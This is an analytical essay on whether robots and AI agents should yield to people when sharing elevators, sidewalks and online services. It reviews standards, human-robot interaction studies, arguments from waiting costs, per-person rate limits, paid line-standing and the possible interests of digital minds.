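The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has begun work on more detailed rules for "public-area mobile robots" in its ISO 4448 series. The first part, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), is a technical report that introduces the subject and outlines the later parts. It notes that many cities and regions have no detailed regulations for such robots, because they have too little experience managing them.

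Three of the planned parts bear directly on giving way. Part 5 covers robots' access to paths that people use, Part 7 their behaviour on those paths, and Part 8 the signals they give to people. ISO received proposals for all three on May 2, 2024, and Part 5 was still listed as a proposal in July 2026. Other parts are further along. Work on Part 2, about how operators would run these robots, began in October 2025. Work on Part 3, about how a robot should anticipate risks some distance ahead, began in May 2026, according to *Intelligent transport systems*, a listing by DIN, the German standards institute. The series therefore does not yet provide an international standard on how robots should yield.

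The first part does define a quantity that could make the statutes more precise. The "shy distance" is the minimum distance from bystanders that an authority tells robots to try to keep, and rules for particular situations can use fractions or multiples of it. If a city set the shy distance at one metre, a robot might be allowed to pass another robot at half that distance but have to stay three times that distance behind a person it is following.

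Such a rule would often force a robot to wait. On a sidewalk 1.8 metres wide, a robot and a pedestrian who each take up 60 centimetres have at most 60 centimetres left between them. A robot that must keep a metre away cannot pass, so it has to wait in a driveway or a wider stretch until the person has gone by. But the definition only requires the robot to attempt to keep its distance, and the robot cannot stop a pedestrian from walking up to it.

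ISO also separates right of way from what it calls social rights. In its view, robots, like bicycles, have no social rights, but a robot may sometimes have the right of way, as a bicycle with a rider often does. Florida's crosswalk rule fits this description. A driver who stops for a robot is following a rule that keeps traffic orderly, which does not imply that the robot's time is worth anything to the robot.

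### Yielding or keeping to the queue

People might be satisfied with less priority over robots than the statutes require. A resident who would be annoyed if a robot pushed ahead of her at the elevator may not mind waiting for one that got there first. The people-first rule and first come, first served differ only when the robot arrives first, so people's preferences matter most in that case.

In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 30 people, with an average age of 27, encounter a robot at an elevator. The robot was a model already used for commercial deliveries in South Korea. It was 69 centimetres tall, with a face and two eyes, and a researcher steered it by remote control. Participants were told that because of a weight limit, the elevator could carry either one person or the robot. Each participant encountered three robot behaviours in random order and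 rated them on scales from 1 to 7.

| Robot's behaviour | Who was there first | Who boarded first | How quick the wait felt | Sociability | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | Person | Robot | 3.07 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Yielding | Robot | Person | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.20 |
| Order of arrival | Person | Person | 5.51 | 5.00 | 5.31 |

Cutting in scored significantly worse on all three measures than yielding or going in order of arrival, and those two did not differ significantly on any measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders want a robot to respect the queue but do not require it to yield.

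The experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. In the order-of-arrival condition, the person always arrived first, so the person boarded first under both of the behaviours that scored well. No participant saw a robot arrive first and board first. The ratings show that people are about equally happy to go first whether they had arrived first or the robot gave up its place.

The missing case, in which the robot arrives first and takes its turn, would also help explain why people disliked cutting in. The robot cut in during only one condition, which was also the only one where the participant missed the elevator. Participants may have objected to the unfairness, to missing the elevator, or to both. If they gave similarly low ratings to a robot that took its turn, missing the elevator would be the likelier explanation, and a robot that followed the order of arrival would still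 annoy people.

With 30 participants, the study could detect the gap of more than a point in acceptance between cutting in and the other behaviours, but it could easily have missed a real preference of a few tenths of a point between yielding and going in order of arrival.

The same people also acted as customers. They ordered an item through an app and waited in an office, where they watched a 35-second video, from the robot's point of view, of one of the three behaviours at the elevator. In a fourth condition they saw only a progress display for the same length of time. Customers' acceptance did not differ significantly between the robot cutting in (5.69), yielding (5.59) and keeping to the order of arrival (5.79).

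Customers responded mainly to whether they could see the robot at all. They rated the delivery's speed between 5.26 and 5.74 with a video and at 4.40 with the progress display, although both took equally long. Participants also drew diagrams of how they felt at each stage, and in 49 of 90 the low point came while the robot was travelling, partly because they weren't sure it could find its way through the building.

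Customers accepted robots cutting in line slightly more than yielding, which does not support Kim and colleagues' claim that customers and bystanders both expect robots not to cut in line. The study also cannot show that customers would tolerate the delay that yielding causes, because every delivery took the same time. A customer who approves of a robot letting a neighbour go first might approve less if it lets four elevators go and the soup is cold when it arrives.

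Bystanders care about how long a robot takes as well as how politely it behaves. Kim, Bak and Kim (2024), in *Which Robot Do You Prefer When Boarding an Elevator*, showed videos to 374 office workers who share their building with real robots. The workers' satisfaction depended on how long the robot took to board, where it positioned itself and, most of all, how competent it seemed. People may therefore give a robot little credit for yielding if it does so slowly enough to hold up the elevator.

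### Asking to go first

A robot can also ask to go first. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 335 native English speakers whose average age was 42. Participants watched first-person videos. In the scenario, they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping at a small elevator in a high-rise when a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall arrived with a food delivery. Only one of them could ride, and if the robot went first, the participant had to sit through a real 30-second wait.

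Before the encounter, participants read either that the robot was programmed to be submissive and would give priority to people, or that it was programmed to be dominant and would not always do so. In the first round, the robot arrived without speaking. In the second, it either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or commanded "Let me go first!", and added that it had to deliver the food before it got cold. Participants then chose who should go first before seeing what the robot did.

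| What participants expected | Request | What the robot did | Let it go first without a request | Let it go first after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes first | Polite | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Robot waits | Polite | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Robot waits | Polite | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| Robot goes first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |
| Robot waits | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
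| Robot waits | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |

A majority gave way in every group but the last, and in that group half did. The 83% figure is the most striking, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so any of these percentages could be off by ten points or more. The 83% was not statistically significantly different from the 68% in the second row, or from the 65% who obeyed a command from a robot they expected to go first. Participants liked the polite request better than the command, but the study did not show that it made them more likely to give way.

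The evidence that a spoken request helps the robot is clearer. The share of participants who gave way rose by 16 to 35 percentage points after a request, and the rise was significant in every group except the last. Some of the rise may have other causes, however. The silent round always came first, so participants had already been through the situation once when the robot spoke. The robot also gave a reason, that somebody's dinner was getting cold, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reason from the effect of being asked.

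People may agree to let a robot go first when asked without supporting its right to do so. In the groups where the robot went first, it did so whatever the participant had chosen. Among participants who had expected it to wait, those who had agreed to let it go gave it average acceptance scores of 0.42 after a polite request and 0.01 after a command. Those who had wanted to go first themselves, and whose choice the robot ignored, gave it about −1.2 whether it had asked politely or given a command.

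Participants also said what they would do if a human courier behaved the same way, and in three of the groups they were significantly more willing to give way to the courier than to the robot. When the robot asked politely and then waited, 86% would have given way to a courier and 68% to the robot. The figures were 72% and 50% when it gave a command and waited, and 76% and 56% when it gave a command and went first against expectations.

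The customer's dinner gets just as cold in either case, so participants must have been responding to something else. They may have given the customer's interest less weight when a robot was making the delivery. Or they may have been considering the courier, who has a shift to finish and perhaps a rating to protect. In that case they were right to treat the two differently, because the courier has a claim of their own, while the robot's claim comes only from the customer. The comparison is also uneven, because participants watched the robot on video but had to imagine the courier, and people may picture themselves as more generous than they are.

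Babel and colleagues suggest that society may need to reconsider the low status of service robots, particularly when robots act as proxies for people. But they also want safeguards for people who need the elevator or cannot stand for long, and they think people should be able to refuse a robot's request without feeling ashamed. That last condition may be hard to meet, because a man with a bad knee may find it easier to agree than to explain himself in front of his neighbours.

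A much older survey had already suggested that the robot should ask. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), by the robotics researcher AJung Moon, describes how the Open Roboethics initiative put twelve versions of the elevator problem to eight people. The versions varied in whether the person in the way was empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, whether that person was waiting for the elevator or already in it, and whether the robot's mail was urgent. Respondents ranked four actions the robot could take: yielding, standing there doing nothing, telling the person to get out, and explaining its errand and asking whether the person was in a hurry.

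When the mail was not urgent, respondents wanted the robot to yield to everyone. When it was urgent, they preferred that the robot explain and ask, even if the person was in a wheelchair, and they liked doing nothing least. The researchers then used the rankings to train a robot to choose the favoured response in each situation. The survey had only eight respondents, far too few to generalize from, and one or two different answers might have changed how the robot behaved. Its lasting contribution is the option of explaining and asking, which lets the robot find out how much the other person would lose by waiting. Neither strict priority nor order of arrival takes that loss into account.

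Asking also takes up people's attention. A request once a week is polite, but residents of a building with twenty robots could have to negotiate every time they go downstairs. A robot that asks only when its errand is urgent, and otherwise yields silently, would bother them much less.

### How a robot shows that it is yielding

A robot that yields silently still has to show that it is yielding. If it just stops, a pedestrian cannot tell whether it is letting her pass, is lost or is about to start again. She may stop too, and both lose time.

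Moving backwards seems to be the clearest way for a robot to signal that it is giving way. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) showed 102 people videos of a robot yielding at a doorway with different cues, and retreating was the most socially acceptable. This is probably because retreating opens up the space the person needs, and a robot about to go through a door has no reason to back away from it.

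The South Korean internet company Naver has a fleet of delivery robots at its headquarters. *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, from its laboratory Naver Labs Europe, describes similar signals for elevators. To yield, the robot moves slowly backwards while blue lights pulse. To claim priority, it moves slowly forwards with an alert sound and a blue light that shows its direction. Most participants understood both signals. They found the backward movement polite and the forward movement more efficient but more aggressive. They thought only an urgent errand would justify claiming priority this way.

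People also judge a robot's intentions by where it waits. A robot beside the elevator doors seems to be waiting to board, while one against the far wall seems in no hurry. *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* (2022) proposed that robots have simpler habits of their own at elevators rather than copy everything people do. Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023) then tested this approach in person in *Investigating the integration of human-like and machine-like robot behaviors*, with a researcher secretly controlling the robot. According to Naver Labs Europe's summary of the work, people liked the robot to have a fixed waiting place because they could see it and knew what to expect, but they also wanted it to move when circumstances changed.

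A fixed waiting place that works in one lobby may block the mailboxes in another. In *Robots waiting for the elevator*, Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to find acceptable places for a robot to wait. Few labelled examples existed, so they generated artificial lobby scenes and had experts mark where a robot could stand.

People also mistake a robot's incidental movements for signals. Naver Labs Europe found that when a robot turned slightly or paused for a safety check, people often thought it had done so on purpose, and some took back the right of way. This can be dangerous. If a robot's sensors make it hesitate while boarding an elevator, a resident may take the pause as an invitation and step forward just as the robot starts again. The robot would do better to back away and let her board than to continue.

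The signal must also come early. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people walked towards a robot in a straight corridor. In initial tests, a robot that reacted only when it was 2 or 4 metres away seemed abrupt and made people feel less safe, so the main tests used 6, 8 and 10 metres. If a person walks at 1.3 metres a second and a robot approaches at 0.8, they close a gap of 4 metres in about two seconds and one of 8 metres in nearly four. Two seconds leave the person little time to notice the robot, work out what it is doing and choose a side.

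Some participants in the same study were uneasy about a robot that kept to one side of the corridor from the start, even though it was never in their way, because they could not tell whether it would suddenly change course. A robot that starts in the middle and moves aside at 8 metres gives up less space overall, but the move shows that it has detected the person.

Following these findings, a robot at the apartment elevator would wait to one side of the doors. When a resident approached, it would roll back a little with its lights pulsing, then stay completely still until she was inside and the doors had closed. None of this would help a blind resident, who would need the robot to make a sound. Kim and colleagues accepted only participants without significant visual or hearing impairments, so their results don't show how a blind resident would experience the robot's behaviour.

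### Crowds and city streets

In both of the main elevator experiments, one person met one robot. People might answer differently about a crowded lobby at lunchtime, where a robot that always yields could wait indefinitely. Residents who have watched it wait might think it fair for the robot to take the next elevator, or they might object more strongly because they have been waiting too. Kim and colleagues recommend that future studies vary crowding and time pressure.

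Signals also become harder to read in a group. When a robot backs away from the doors, three people may each think it is yielding to somebody else, and it may back into a fourth. One person may wave the robot in even though the others have not agreed to wait for it.

A video also cannot convey what it is like to stand beside a heavy machine. Babel and colleagues point out that a robot's size, weight and speed, and how close to the doors it stops, might affect whether people give way. These factors could make people more or less likely to do so. Someone who would refuse to give way to a robot on a screen might step back from a real one, even if they still objected to giving way.

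People often seem to step back for robots on the street. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study of delivery robots on crowded city streets, found that people passively accommodated them. Office workers on their lunch breaks and local residents stopped to watch them. People also seemed less concerned about keeping their distance from the robots than from one another, and they freely touched the robots and fiddled with their antennas.

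If that is typical, a duty to yield may have less effect on a busy sidewalk than its wording suggests, because pedestrians often move before the robot has to. Stepping around a robot is also poor evidence of consent, since the person may be curious, indifferent, or annoyed and in too much of a hurry to complain. The field researchers also spoke to people who work on the street all day, including leaflet distributors, sanitation workers, couriers and elderly people who collect recyclables. Moving aside takes more effort for someone pushing a loaded cart than for an office worker, and the person with the cart may have to do it many times a day.

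## Arguments for putting people first

The traffic laws of Florida, New Hampshire and Texas put a person on foot ahead of a delivery robot without giving a reason. The obvious one is that delay can be bad for the person and can't be bad for the robot. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A party has a claim to a scarce resource only if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it, and the resource would serve those interests.
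2. Today's AI agents have no interests of their own, or at least none that waiting harms.
3. So when a person and an agent want the same resource, the person has a claim to it and the agent has none, and the person should go first.

Some claims have nothing to do with need, and the first step may seem to overlook them. A diner who has reserved a table can insist on it even if someone hungrier walks in, and would have a complaint if the restaurant broke its promise. But even if an agent made the booking, the restaurant owes the table to the diner, not to the agent.

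The second step doesn't need a theory of consciousness, because the argument works whether or not anything can be good or bad for an agent, as long as waiting isn't. An agent waiting for a web page keeps its progress in memory and does nothing until the page arrives. It then resumes from the same place, whether the wait took a second or an hour.

The argument goes wrong at the third step, which compares the person's claim only with the agent's own and ignores the agent's derivative claim. Almost every agent has one. Even a robot returning empty to its depot has an owner who wants it for the next delivery.

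The argument does show that an agent adds nothing to its principal's claim. Displaying a sad face doesn't give a robot a better claim to the elevator, and a robot that has already let nine people go first deserves nothing for waiting. Its customer may deserve something, because the customer has been waiting too.

### What waiting costs each side

A second argument for putting people first is that delay usually harms a person more than it harms an agent's principal. This argument doesn't depend on moral status. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how AI agents may change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that economists' models of bargaining assume impatience because people's time and attention are scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead. It can start negotiating for a summer rental more than a year ahead, hold many negotiations at once and keep them all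 going for months. An agent can also work while it waits, whereas a patient in a waiting room can answer a few emails at best. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of agents that share one person's attention, recommends software that lets agents carry on with other tasks after asking a question.

People who wait in line get what they want later, and they also lose the time they spend standing there. Sending an agent avoids the second harm but not the first. Suppose Ana is queuing for lunch and Ben has sent a robot. A ten-minute delay leaves both of them hungry for ten more minutes, but Ana spends those minutes on her feet while Ben gets on with his work. If everything else is equal, the delay is worse for Ana, so this version of the argument puts her first even though it counts Ben's hunger as much as hers.

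Other things are often not equal, though. Ben may be diabetic, or Ana may be early for a film. It also matters how long each party needs at the counter. Suppose each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm to Ana and 0.3 to Ben. Serving Ana takes a minute, and the robot needs only ten seconds to collect a bag. If Ana goes first, Ben waits an extra minute, which does 0.3 units of harm. If the robot goes first, Ana waits an extra ten seconds, which does about 0.17. Letting the robot go first therefore does less harm overall, even though each minute of waiting harms Ana more than three times as much. In general, the party with the higher ratio of harm per minute of waiting to minutes needed at the counter should go first. That ratio is 1 for Ana and 1.8 for Ben.

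The argument about waiting therefore supports putting people first by default when nobody knows much about the errand, unless the agent needs the resource for much less time than the person does. This default fits most meetings at an elevator. It may not fit a busy website where an agent wants a single price and the person behind it in the queue wants to generate a long report.

### The person behind the robot

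People who push past Ben's robot make Ben wait, even though they never see him. In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) base a case for robots on this point. (Their lead author also ran the experiment in which a robot asked to go first at an elevator.) They accept that people should have priority over machines as such. But some robots represent people, and bystanders rarely give robots priority and can't easily tell how far a robot represents someone. Bystanders will therefore sometimes deny an absent person the priority that person deserves. They conclude that in many cases people ought to treat a robot as they would treat the human it stands in for, out of respect for that human's rights, and they make no claim for the robot's.

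To find out whether people think of the human behind the machine, researchers gave 86 online participants written descriptions of 11 conflicts, with pictures. The participants' average age was 30, and many lived in Portugal, South Africa or Poland. For each conflict, they moved a slider from 0 to 100% to show how likely they were to give the machine priority. The average ranged from 29% for an empty self-driving car competing for the same parking space to 83% for a service robot standing in line for food.

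Two of the conflicts came in two versions. Average willingness was 20 points higher when the car was full of passengers than when it was empty. In the other conflict, a telepresence robot, which lets a distant user see, speak and move around a building, asked for priority at an elevator. Willingness was 14 points higher when a user was connected than when no one was.

Babel and colleagues interpret these gaps as a bias. They argue that an unbiased person would treat the empty car like the full one, because it could be on its way to collect several people. But the car in the scenario was looking for a place to park. If it has to drive on to the next space, no passengers lose time, whereas those in a full car do. The waiting-cost argument therefore supports a gap of some size. Participants always saw the empty car before the full one, so the contrast itself may have suggested that passengers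 should make a difference.

The 83% is hard to compare with the other figures. The robot was already ahead in the food queue, and participants were asked whether they would "accept" its priority, whereas in most of the other conflicts the machine asked them to give something up. Their answers may show respect for the order of arrival more than concern for whoever had ordered the food. One participant said both that the robot was fetching food for someone and that it "got there first". Another thought it unfair to skip the line "even if it's just a robot". People can evidently let a robot keep its place without regarding it as an equal, and participants gave the machine a lower social status than their own in 8 of the 11 scenarios.

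Some other participants overlooked the principal. "The robot can wait. I am a human," wrote a 61-year-old man about a delivery robot at an elevator. A younger man reasoned that deliveries are rarely urgent and that the machine wouldn't be upset about waiting. He was right about the machine but didn't consider the customer. A third participant noticed the difference between Ana and Ben, and said he would feel a little cheated by the telepresence robot because its user wasn't waiting there in person.

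Babel and colleagues also make a proposal they call more radical, that people should assume a robot represents someone when they can't tell, so that no human loses out. However, a person who steps aside for a robot on a trivial errand loses out too. It would be more accurate to treat an unknown robot as an absent person who will get something late, rather than as a person standing in line. That is enough reason not to push in front of the robot, but usually not enough to give up one's own place.

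The comparison changes if the owner can't stand in line at all. If Ben uses a wheelchair and the shop has steps, the robot may be his only way of queuing, and a rule that everyone present goes ahead of robots would put him last every time he wanted lunch. Babel and colleagues expect people to be more willing to queue behind a robot shopping for a disabled owner than behind one of a rich owner's many robots. They also worry that if every robot has the same rights as the person it represents, someone with ten robots may have ten times the rights of someone with none. They leave this problem open, but suggest that laws may have to stop people from overusing robots for tasks such as queuing.

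### One person, fifty agents

Numbers are an even bigger problem with software, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Agents can therefore multiply until people who come in person get next to nothing. This is a third argument for putting people first, and it doesn't depend on moral status either. Shahidi and colleagues give job applications as an example. When AI makes tailored cover letters easy to write, each applicant has a reason to send more of them, and employers then struggle to find the right candidate among so many applications.

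When a service divides its capacity equally, an operator gains by splitting one agent into many, as in the max-min example. Others can respond by doing the same. Suppose 100 people share a service that can answer 1,000 requests a minute, so each gets 10. If each person sends 50 agents, each agent gets 0.2 requests a minute, so each person still gets 10 but now pays for 50 agents. Anyone who still uses the service in person, without agents, gets only 0.2 requests a minute.

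Agents may not hold back on their own. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), small groups of agents competed for a shared resource. At each step, every agent decided whether to try for it, without knowing how much was available or how many others were competing. When the resource was scarce, mixing different AI models and letting agents learn from rewards made dangerous overloads more common, although the risk fell when agents formed "tribes". No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would lose, but it suggests that better agents won't eliminate the crowding.

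Strict priority for people would solve this problem, but so would treating each person's agents as one claimant. All 100 people would then get their 10 requests however many agents they sent, and nobody would have to check who was human. The service would have to decide whether someone with 50 agents has one claim or 50.

Fairness depends on counting the people who would be worse off, rather than the agents or their operators, and giving each person one fair share for everything they want. If 50 agents are all watching the same clinic's website for one patient, she has one claim, because only one appointment is at stake. If she sends them on 50 different errands, such as renewing a passport or finding a school place, each errand matters to her. But other people have errands too, and being able to afford more agents doesn't entitle her to have hers done first. If a travel company's 50 agents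 are each booking a holiday for a different customer, 50 people have claims, even though one company runs all the agents.

Network engineers argued about fair sharing long before AI agents existed. Internet equipment often divides capacity among flows, each of which is one transfer of data between two programs. In *Flow Rate Fairness*, Briscoe calls this "bonkers" and argues that we owe fairness to people, companies and institutions. He compares it to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, without asking how many boxes each person gets. He also imagines a refugee camp where workers divide each loaf equally among whoever is in line, and one man turns up in every line. A limit on how many agents a person may run at once has the same weakness, since the person can run them one after another.

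Briscoe instead proposes measuring how much congestion each user's traffic causes. In his example, two users send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a line that can carry only 450, so a tenth of the traffic doesn't fit. Over half a second, the first user is responsible for 10 kilobits of that excess and the second for 15. If the second user splits her traffic into 50 flows, she is still responsible for 15. When the line has room for everyone, both figures are zero. A service could similarly limit agents by the total congestion that all of one principal's agents cause, however many there are.

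This measure stops people from gaining by splitting their traffic, but it doesn't give them equal shares. Briscoe accepts that people who pay more may cause more congestion, though he would let a university, for example, divide its capacity equally among students. Other engineers thought he went too far. A document from the internet's Network Working Group defends rough equality between flows as a goal for simple, ordinary traffic, and warns that charging for congestion could require more complex arrangements between internet providers. Limiting a person's total also requires a way to identify their traffic. An engineer quoted in *why fair sharing?* (Wroclawski, 2007) wanted to link fairness to the humans behind the traffic, but thought this would require a very different network.

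Services can choose whether to limit requests per agent, per account or per verified person. The table shows what a limit of 100 requests an hour would allow in two cases. In the first, a person runs 50 agents through 5 accounts. In the second, a travel company runs 50 agents through one account for 300 customers.

| Limit applies to each | Person with 50 agents | Company with 300 customers | How to get around it |
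|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5,000 | 5,000 | Start more agents |
| Account | 500 | 100 | Open more accounts |
| Verified person | 100 | 100 if one employee verifies, 30,000 if every customer does | Borrow other people's identities |

A limit per account works only if accounts are hard to get, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person banned from a platform can create new ones. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party pretends to be many. An account limit can also be too strict, as it would be for the travel company's customers.

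Limits per verified person already exist on a small scale. World, an identity company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's eyes to confirm that each is a unique human. Its AgentKit software, whose test launch ForkLog reported in March 2026, lets a person lend this proof to an agent without revealing who they are. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, explains that an ordinary access key proves only that someone owns an account, while AgentKit proves that there is a human behind the agent. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, two agents with the same human behind them share one allowance of free trial searches at Exa, a search service. So a person can't get more free searches by running more agents.

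However, Exa's allowance covers only free searches, and an agent that has used them up can pay for more. That matters little for searches, which Exa can keep selling, but it would matter a great deal for concert tickets. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that agents that can pay can easily monopolise scarce goods, so sellers should also limit each human's share. World has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. A bigger obstacle is that few people can take part. World claims nearly 18 million verified people, according to TodayOnChain, or roughly one person in 450. For now, a service could offer verified people a higher limit, but serving only them would turn almost everyone away.

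### Paying for a place in line

A limit per person also fails if people sell their places. Someone could pay 49 strangers to lend their identities to agents, much as lobbyists in Washington have long paid people to stand in line for them. *The moral limits of markets* (Sandel, 2012) describes companies that hire homeless people to hold places in line for congressional hearings so that clients can arrive at the last minute. HeraldNet's *Lobbyists criticized for paying for spot in line* describes one hearing where dozens of stand-ins had been waiting since three in the morning. Clients paid up to $60 an hour, and the stand-ins could earn $8 an hour or more. The New York Times reported a rate of about $50 an hour at the Supreme Court, where seats cost as much as $6,000.

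The bike messenger at the front of the hearing line defended paid line-standing by saying that anybody can come and wait. Economists add that both sides gain, since the client would rather have the seat than the money and the stand-in would rather have the money than the free time. But the trade also affects the person who queued at dawn and found the places gone. And a high price doesn't show that the buyer wants the seat most. As Saylor Academy points out in its course material, a rich person may be able to outbid a poor person who wants something much more.

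Sandel's own objection is to what is being sold. He told The New York Times that selling seats at the Supreme Court lets money dominate democracy. Wechsler (2012) reports in *Summer Reading* that Sandel also asks whether Congress could charge admission to its hearings, and argues that nobody would accept this. A line-standing company achieves much the same result. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, repeats his harsher example of public hospitals in China, where people queue for days for a doctor's appointment and then sell their places to patients who are too ill to wait or can afford not to.

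An agent can stand in for a person in a queue at almost no cost. This removes part of the objection to stand-ins, because a cleaner could afford an agent as easily as a lobbyist could. But it also weakens the case for having a queue, because getting up at three in the morning to wait for a public hearing shows that a person wants to attend, and sending an agent does not. If a public body uses the wait to test how much people care, it has a good reason to put those who come themselves ahead of agents. The test is also biased, since a nurse on a night shift may care as much as anyone and still be unable to queue.

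A simple people-first rule would get this case wrong. The lobbyist would go ahead of the nurse by paying a person $50 an hour to wait in line, because the nurse's stand-in is software. To avoid rewarding people who can afford human help, the rule would have to treat a hired person's place in line as a derivative claim, just like an AI agent's. The hired person does get cold and tired, but wants wages rather than a seat, and earns more the longer the line takes.

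Such a rule is hard to enforce even among people. In 2015 the Supreme Court told lawyers they could no longer pay others to hold their places in line (Fortune, *Supreme Court tells lawyers they can’t pay people to stand in line*, 2015). But people kept selling places in the line for the general public. SCOTUSblog later described a company's employee asking $800 for one, and two women who received $400 each for theirs.

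### Unequal access to agents

Line-standing favors people with money, and agents may too. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They think agents differ from earlier technology because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and because agents compete with one another directly on their users' behalf. Evidence on the effects of this competition is still early, but according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), several studies of negotiations between agents have found that the weaker agent predictably does worse.

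Putting people first protects those who have no agent from those who do, which is a good reason for the rule wherever many users of a public service still have no agent. However, Sharp and colleagues also expect agents to help people who struggle with bureaucracy fill out forms and claim benefits they are entitled to. People with few alternatives are likely to depend on agents the most. If a benefits office dealt with every human applicant before any agent, a man who relies on an agent because he can't read the form would wait behind a woman who easily filled it out herself.

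A limit per person works better here, because it lets the man use his single agent but stops a wealthier applicant from sending 50. It doesn't address differences in quality between agents, and the wealthier applicant's agent may make far better use of its one turn. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires giving everyone access to a useful agent, even if some people have better ones. A government that adopted this idea would need to let the agents it provides take their turn in line instead of sending them to the back.

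*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether this inequality would be worse than the existing kind, and adds that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms now have over their users. People already get ahead by having assistants, good lawyers or free time, and a queue that excluded agents would leave those advantages in place.

### If AI systems come to have interests

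All of this assumes that nothing is at stake for the agents themselves. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if some future AI systems were conscious and had desires, so that their interests mattered in their own right, those systems could have much stronger claims to resources than people do. One reason is that they might need far less to live on. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when energy is scarce.

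Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute wait would feel like a week. This undermines the assumption that waiting does an agent no harm, but only if the agent keeps running while it waits. An agent whose operator paused it would experience no delay. Even a pause could harm a mind that its operator planned to delete at midnight, because the mind would have less time to run before then.

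Copying conscious AI agents would be a moral problem as well as a practical one. Fifty copies would each have their own interests, so counting them as one claimant would no longer be obviously fair. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a government paid every digital mind the same basic income as every person, fast-copying minds could exhaust the budget, and the payment might fall below what a human needs to survive.

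It is far from certain that such minds will exist. According to *Digital Minds*, an overview of the research questions, the designs that produce consciousness may have little commercial value, but some influential researchers are deliberately building systems with features associated with consciousness. If conscious systems were profitable, copying could quickly make them numerous.

One argument is that people are entitled to favour their own kind, much as governments spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this argument because people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals. The argument might also support favouring some AI systems, since someone could have closer ties to an AI assistant they work with every day than to a stranger on another continent.

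A better reply accepts that equal interests deserve equal weight but denies that everyone must therefore get equal turns. David Mathers makes this argument in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, using the example of disability benefits. Few people think these benefits discriminate unfairly against people without disabilities, who need the money less. By the same reasoning, a person who would lose more by waiting could go ahead of a digital mind with the same moral status. Mathers also distinguishes the claims of individuals from those of groups. A million digital minds may together have more at stake than one person, but that doesn't make any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. So having many copies elsewhere wouldn't give a conscious agent in a queue a stronger claim to the next turn.

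Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle of "substrate non-discrimination", which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Mathers also argues that someone who believes only biological brains can be conscious can accept this principle and still deny that any AI system has interests. So assuming that today's agents have no interests isn't automatically a prejudice, though it could be a factual mistake.

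Limits on copies could also remain justified. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could duplicate themselves at will, countries would stop them from winning elections that way, for example by making each person share one vote with their copies. If that would be fair to human copies, they think a similar rule may be fair to digital ones. A server could make an agent's copies share its place in the queue. Sharing would be much harder to defend if the copies needed the resource to stay alive, since they didn't ask to exist. In that case, the limit should apply to making the copies. If people could ever have children as quickly as digital agents can be copied, Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring prospective parents to put up enough money in advance to support their offspring.

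They also look for a policy that both sides could accept. Giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01% would be almost ideal for someone who wants the most total well-being. It might also be over 90% as good for people as having everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so rich. Mathers finds the 90% figure poorly explained. A similar compromise on a crowded server would guarantee people a minimum share of capacity, however many agents there are. A small share could be enough because there is a limit to how fast people can click.

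An operator can therefore adopt some of these rules without settling whether agents have interests. If agents have none, a person waiting at a counter should still usually go ahead of an agent, and one principal's 50 agents should still not get 50 shares. If some do have interests, the operator can keep both rules as long as pausing those agents doesn't harm them and the copies don't need the resource to survive. A rule that any person goes before any agent, however trivial the person's errand, is wrong in either case, because delaying the robot bringing the insulin harms the customer who has run out.

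## First come, first served when one side is faster

Serving everyone in order of arrival avoids having to judge whose request matters more, and lawmakers have long relied on it. The US Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required messages to go out "in the order of their reception", except that government dispatches went first. *Queues in Law*, by Perry and Zarsky, mentions this statute and the fund that compensated people harmed by BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The fund handled claims in a single queue but let claimants in financial need skip to the front. Perry and Zarsky argue that no single set of reasons justifies the rule everywhere it applies. Only some of the usual reasons hold when agents compete with people.

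### Why order of arrival seems fair

Many people feel that whoever came first has a right to go first. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, deny that there is a general right of this kind. A man with a full cart will be angry if a shopper with two items pushes in front of him, but he won't mind if she uses the express checkout. She arrives later and leaves earlier in both cases, but at the express checkout she is following the store's rules. In another of their examples, a government announces that it will decide by the end of the week how to distribute a scarce flu drug, and frightened people start lining up at once. John and Millum doubt that this obliges the government to serve them first.

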